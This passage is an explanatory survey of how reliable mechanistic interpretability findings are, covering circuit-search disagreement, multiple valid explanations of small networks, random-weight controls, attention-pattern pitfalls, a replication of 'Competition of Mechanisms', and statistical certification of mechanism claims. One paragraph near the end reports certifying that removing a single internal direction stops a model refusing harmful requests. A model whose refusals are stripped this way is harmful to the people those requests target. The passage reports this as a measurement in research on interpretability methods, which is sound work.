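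The organizers tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on its internal states was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty as it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both results varied by several points between parts of the data, so it isn't certain which method is better. Neither method involves finding out how the model solves the problem, so an entry that does would have to beat 69% to show that the extra work was worthwhile.

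The organizers planned to publish the final results on December 1, 2026, but none seem to have appeared by December 5. The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describes the task as telling robust models from spurious ones, which rely on misleading patterns. Even a perfect entry wouldn't quite do that, because the organizers judge robustness by whether a model solves the changed problems. A model with a sound method can still fail a changed problem because the new numbers make the arithmetic harder, as with the grade-school problems in GSM-Symbolic.

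## How reliable are the interpretability findings themselves?

Researchers have to choose how to examine a model's internals, and different choices can lead them to infer different mechanisms. So when a model's errors suggest one mechanism and its internals suggest another, the internals are not necessarily more reliable, even though they seem more direct.

### How often do two analyses agree?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much these choices matter for one behavior of one model. GPT-2 small usually continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Software can search for the circuit responsible, but its user has to choose settings such as how to disable components, how to score the result and how large the circuit may be. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit.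 A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involved.

Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, reached by 41% of the analyses, described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common, reached by 28%, described a small one in the late layers. If only one statement is true of the model, at least 59% of the analyses reached a false one.

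Some of this disagreement may arise because the settings don't all measure the same thing. One score might measure whether the circuit can produce the behavior alone, and another whether the behavior breaks when the circuit is removed. But analyses that used the same score still disagreed 59% of the time.

The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, but this figure may exaggerate their differences, because a circuit of 10 connections that lies wholly inside a circuit of 1,000 shares only 1% with it. Circuits of the same size, which are fairer to compare, disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The search evidently finds something real about the model, but two competent people could still easily reach opposite conclusions. The rates may differ for other models and tasks.

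### Many explanations of one tiny network

Analyses might disagree because the methods are noisy, or because several explanations meet the same standard. Méloux, Portet and colleagues investigated the second possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

The network in their first example had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in many ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. These two methods always give the same answers but have different intermediate results, so at most one of them should describe what a given network does.

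The researchers first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network in every possible combination, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for a logical operation each unit in a circuit could be carrying out, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

One unit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit's activity equals the number of its two inputs that are 1. The unit computes "or" if we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", but it computes "and" if we raise the threshold to 1.5.

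They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might run. A placement passed if patching in activity from another input always changed the output as the algorithm required. Both algorithms had placements that passed, 159 in total. Interventions like these are supposed to distinguish algorithms that are only weakly equivalent, but here they did not.

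XOR is an extreme case because, apart from some random noise, it has only four possible inputs, so a circuit needs only four right answers to count as perfect. A circuit in a language model has to match the model on many more inputs, which rules out more candidates. But a larger network also has more candidates. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

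The number of explanations fell when one network had to learn several logical operations at once, at least up to four. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for a wide range of tasks.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two ways to respond. The first is to stop expecting a single explanation and ask only that an explanation let us predict and control the network. Physicists similarly use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The second is to set stricter criteria, which might require an explanation to account for every part of the network's internal state, justify leaving anything out, and pass several different kinds of test. Preferring the smallest circuit was not enough to single out one explanation in their experiments.

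The first response suits someone who only wants to know where a model will fail, as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions about new inputs. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model follows a general rule if the explanations disagree about that.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to test whether two models share the same explanation without first finding that explanation. This would let researchers compare mechanisms even when they can't agree on how to describe them.

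### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without accounting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks with random weights. Probes can read information from these networks, sparse autoencoders find features that look meaningful, and some circuit searches produce explanations of them. Similarly, in one of the studies in the previous section, a model that had never seen a database schema passed 59% of the checks for a circuit that reads schemas.

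The paper recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If a probe decodes the parity of a sequence with 80% accuracy from the trained model and 78% from the random copy, training has contributed almost nothing to that result. This control exposes methods that find a mechanism even in untrained networks. It can't show which explanation of the XOR network is correct, because that network had learned its task.

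The paper also explains why interventions don't remove the ambiguity of behavioral tests. A large network may contain several pathways that could each produce an answer alone. If a researcher removes one and another takes over, the first will seem unimportant. More targeted interventions, such as removing both pathways together, can help.

### Attention patterns that are easy to read

Some of the simplest interpretability findings come from looking at which tokens a model attends to. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested this kind of finding on strings with more than one type of bracket, where `[()]` is valid and `([)]` is not. The natural way to check such a string is to remember the open brackets and match each closing bracket to the most recent unmatched one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that attend to that bracket,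 as this method would suggest.

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on these strings to predict closing brackets. All the models were at least 97% accurate, but most did not show this pattern. Across models trained from 40 random starting points, the average difference in attention was 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without them, not far below the 2.85 for completely random patterns.

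They also proved that a transformer can solve the task while attending equally to every earlier token. Suppose an opening bracket adds some amount to the average, and its matching closing bracket subtracts the same amount. In `[()](`, the first four brackets cancel out, so only the last one still affects the result. If several brackets are open, the average still shows which came last, because each bracket's contribution also depends on how deeply it is nested. Looking only at this model's attention would reveal nothing related to brackets, because the model tracks them through what each token adds to the average.

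So an uninformative attention pattern is weak evidence that a model lacks an orderly procedure. A readable pattern can also mislead, as with the heads in the previous section that predicted the nesting rule but worked against it.

Interpreting a single weight matrix is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues proved that one can usually prune a large random transformer in two ways to get models that behave quite differently but share any one chosen matrix, so nobody could tell them apart from that matrix alone.

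The researchers criticize only methods that examine one component at a time, and say their results don't contradict studies of whole circuits. Their own experiments support this distinction. Models trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets did much worse on strings of 400 to 500. The closer matching brackets came to canceling out in a model, the better it generalized, and training that encouraged this cancellation improved accuracy on long strings. To measure the cancellation, the researchers had to consider attention together with what each token contributes.

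### Does a finding carry over to other models and prompts?

A finding that holds for the model and prompts in the original study can fail for others. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu and colleagues gave models prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can answer "Apple" from memory or copy "Google" from the prompt. In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads seemed to determine which answer the model gave. Two of them suppressed copying, and multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%.

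*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with a cleaner set of prompts, because only 5,179 of the original 10,000 for GPT-2 small met the requirement that the model be able to give the true answer. The main results held for GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. But in Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The heads that determine the answer may be less specialized in Llama, or the researchers may have missed them because they searched with the logit lens, which may be unreliable in larger models.

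They also changed the wording of the prompts. The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the true answer, out of all its answers that were either true or copied.

| Prompt | Before strengthening the two heads | After |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| Begins with "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| Begins with "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| Begins with "Redefine", ends with a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

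In the last version, the prompt ended with "What company developed iPhone? Answer:" instead of repeating the sentence. This change alone raised the share of true answers about as much as strengthening the heads did, so the original result depended heavily on a prompt that encouraged repetition.

The 94.0% also looks more impressive than it is. Strengthening the heads cut the number of copied answers from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. The remaining answers (about 1,400) were neither. This supports the original claim that these heads suppress copying and don't help the model recall the fact.

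The subject of the prompts also mattered. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics, where a product's name often contains the answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". Strengthening the heads made true answers more common than copied ones in those categories and one other, but copied answers remained more common in all the rest. Someone using these heads to predict GPT-2's errors about films or laws would often have been wrong.

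### When can an experiment settle a claim about mechanism?

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out which claims about mechanism an experiment can settle and how many trials it needs. Their answer depends on what they call information distance.

To calculate it, consider every mechanism that would make the claim false. An average trial gives a certain amount of evidence against each one, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The information distance, D, is the amount of evidence against whichever of these mechanisms is hardest to rule out, if researchers choose the best mix of experiments. When D is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, the average number of trials is at least:

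ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the risk researchers accept of asserting the claim when it is false.

For example, take the claim that swapping a certain set of attention heads changes the answer on more than 90% of prompts. If the true rate is p and the threshold is t, then:

D = p ln(p/t) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − t))

The closer the true rate is to the threshold, the more trials are needed. With a 5% risk of error, a true rate of 94% requires at least 293 trials on average, and a true rate of 91% requires about 5,230.

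He and colleagues built a pair of small networks for which D is zero if researchers see only behavior. In one, four units feed back into each other, while in the other, signals only move forward along a chain. If someone sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give each possible output with exactly the same probability, so no number of such trials can show that the first network contains feedback. Recording one unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. However, the two networks match only at this delay, so a different behavioral test might also separate them.

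The researchers also trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were 100% accurate. They then replaced the activity of some hidden units with those units' activity on another string, and checked whether the network answered as if it had read that other string. The smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

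These sizes depend on the threshold. In GPT-2 small, on the problem about Mary and John, swapping the best set of three heads changed the answer for 90.5% of prompt pairs, and swapping the best set of four did so for 98.2%. The same measurements therefore give a circuit of three heads with a threshold of 90% and four with a threshold of 95%.

Mahale's analyses often disagreed about this same model and behavior. He and colleagues had specified which components to swap, at which token, and what counted as success. This let them check every head and every pair of heads, and establish that at least three heads were needed. Much of the unreliability in circuit findings may therefore come from vague questions.

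### What does a certificate cover?

He and colleagues next tested claims about seven larger language models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the two-name task, recalling the capitals of countries, and multiple-choice questions. For each task, they searched for small sets of heads that seemed to carry the answer. They wrote down their claims and the number of trials they expected to need before starting the final tests on new prompts.

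The researchers certified 220 of 223 claims, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions per claim. All three failures involved the smallest model and a 98% threshold. In those cases, the sets of heads they tested most succeeded 98.0% to 98.1% of the time, too close to the threshold to settle within the 200,000-intervention limit.

The researchers put forward only claims that had passed a pilot test, so they expected them to be true. The success rate of 220 in 223 therefore doesn't mean that the same share of interpretability findings is correct. It shows that the method can confirm true claims of this kind. The protection against false claims comes from α, which limits the chance of certifying any particular one to 5%.

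Researchers usually follow a less strict procedure, in which they try many sets of heads on the same batch of prompts and report one that clears the threshold. When the best set truly fell half a percentage point short, researchers following this procedure would still have claimed success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. An error of half a point is small, but these figures show how easily the best of many candidates can look better than it is.

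This method certifies statements such as "swapping some set of at most three heads at the last token makes the model prefer the other prompt's answer on more than 90% of prompt pairs". The certificate applies only to prompts from the same templates, and other wordings made a large difference in Dotsinski and colleagues' experiments. It doesn't show what the heads compute, or that the model has no other route to the answer.

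It also doesn't rule out smaller sets. Ruling them out requires a separate certificate, and excluding every pair of heads took about 110,000 to 330,000 interventions. At a threshold of 90%, He and colleagues could establish an exact circuit size in only 6 of their 16 combinations of model and task.

A finding's reliability also depends on how success is defined. In another test, they certified that removing a single direction from a model's internal states stops it from refusing in more than 90% of cases where the request is harmful. They counted a response as a refusal if one of 23 phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 12 tokens. The certificate doesn't show whether the model gave any useful help.

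### Do internal findings need behavioral tests?

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that internal methods are too fragile to settle whether language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers often train a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal states. If the probe works on many topics and the states affect the model's answers, they may conclude that the model has beliefs.

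Friedman and Duede object that this evidence fits states other than belief equally well. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer, for example, may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same in different settings, while acceptance can change with what is at stake. A probe trained on labeled sentences can't distinguish the two. To do that, a researcher would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see when the model's answers shift.

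They borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Some fish produce an electric field and use it to find objects in the dark. When two of these fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid jamming each other. Researchers mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. The researchers didn't realize until they watched the fish hunt that prey produce much more localized signals. When they applied localized signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the whole-fish signals had not revealed.

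Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start by studying behavior in many contexts and to use severe tests. A false hypothesis would almost certainly fail such a test, so passing one is strong evidence for the hypothesis. They agree that interpretability is worth pursuing, but not that it is the largest part of the answer. They also acknowledge that behavior in one context may not carry over to another.

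Their argument is convincing for beliefs and intentions, because whether a state is a belief depends partly on how it affects behavior in different situations. It applies less directly to claims about a step in a calculation, such as "this path computes the last digit of the sum". Still, Dotsinski and colleagues' results show that narrower claims also need testing on varied prompts.

The strongest reply in defense of interpretability is that behavioral tests can give no information about a mechanism, as with He and colleagues' pair of networks at that delay. An internal intervention can also be a severe test. If a set of heads didn't carry the name "Mary", swapping those heads would hardly ever change the answer to "John". Researchers can repeat the swap in as many contexts as they like, so interpretability can also meet Friedman and Duede's standard.

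Friedman and Duede could reply that a difference in mechanism that never affects behavior doesn't matter for deciding whether to use a model. But nobody can test every context, and examining a model's internals can suggest which untested ones to try, as it did with the "@@" that disrupted Claude's character count.
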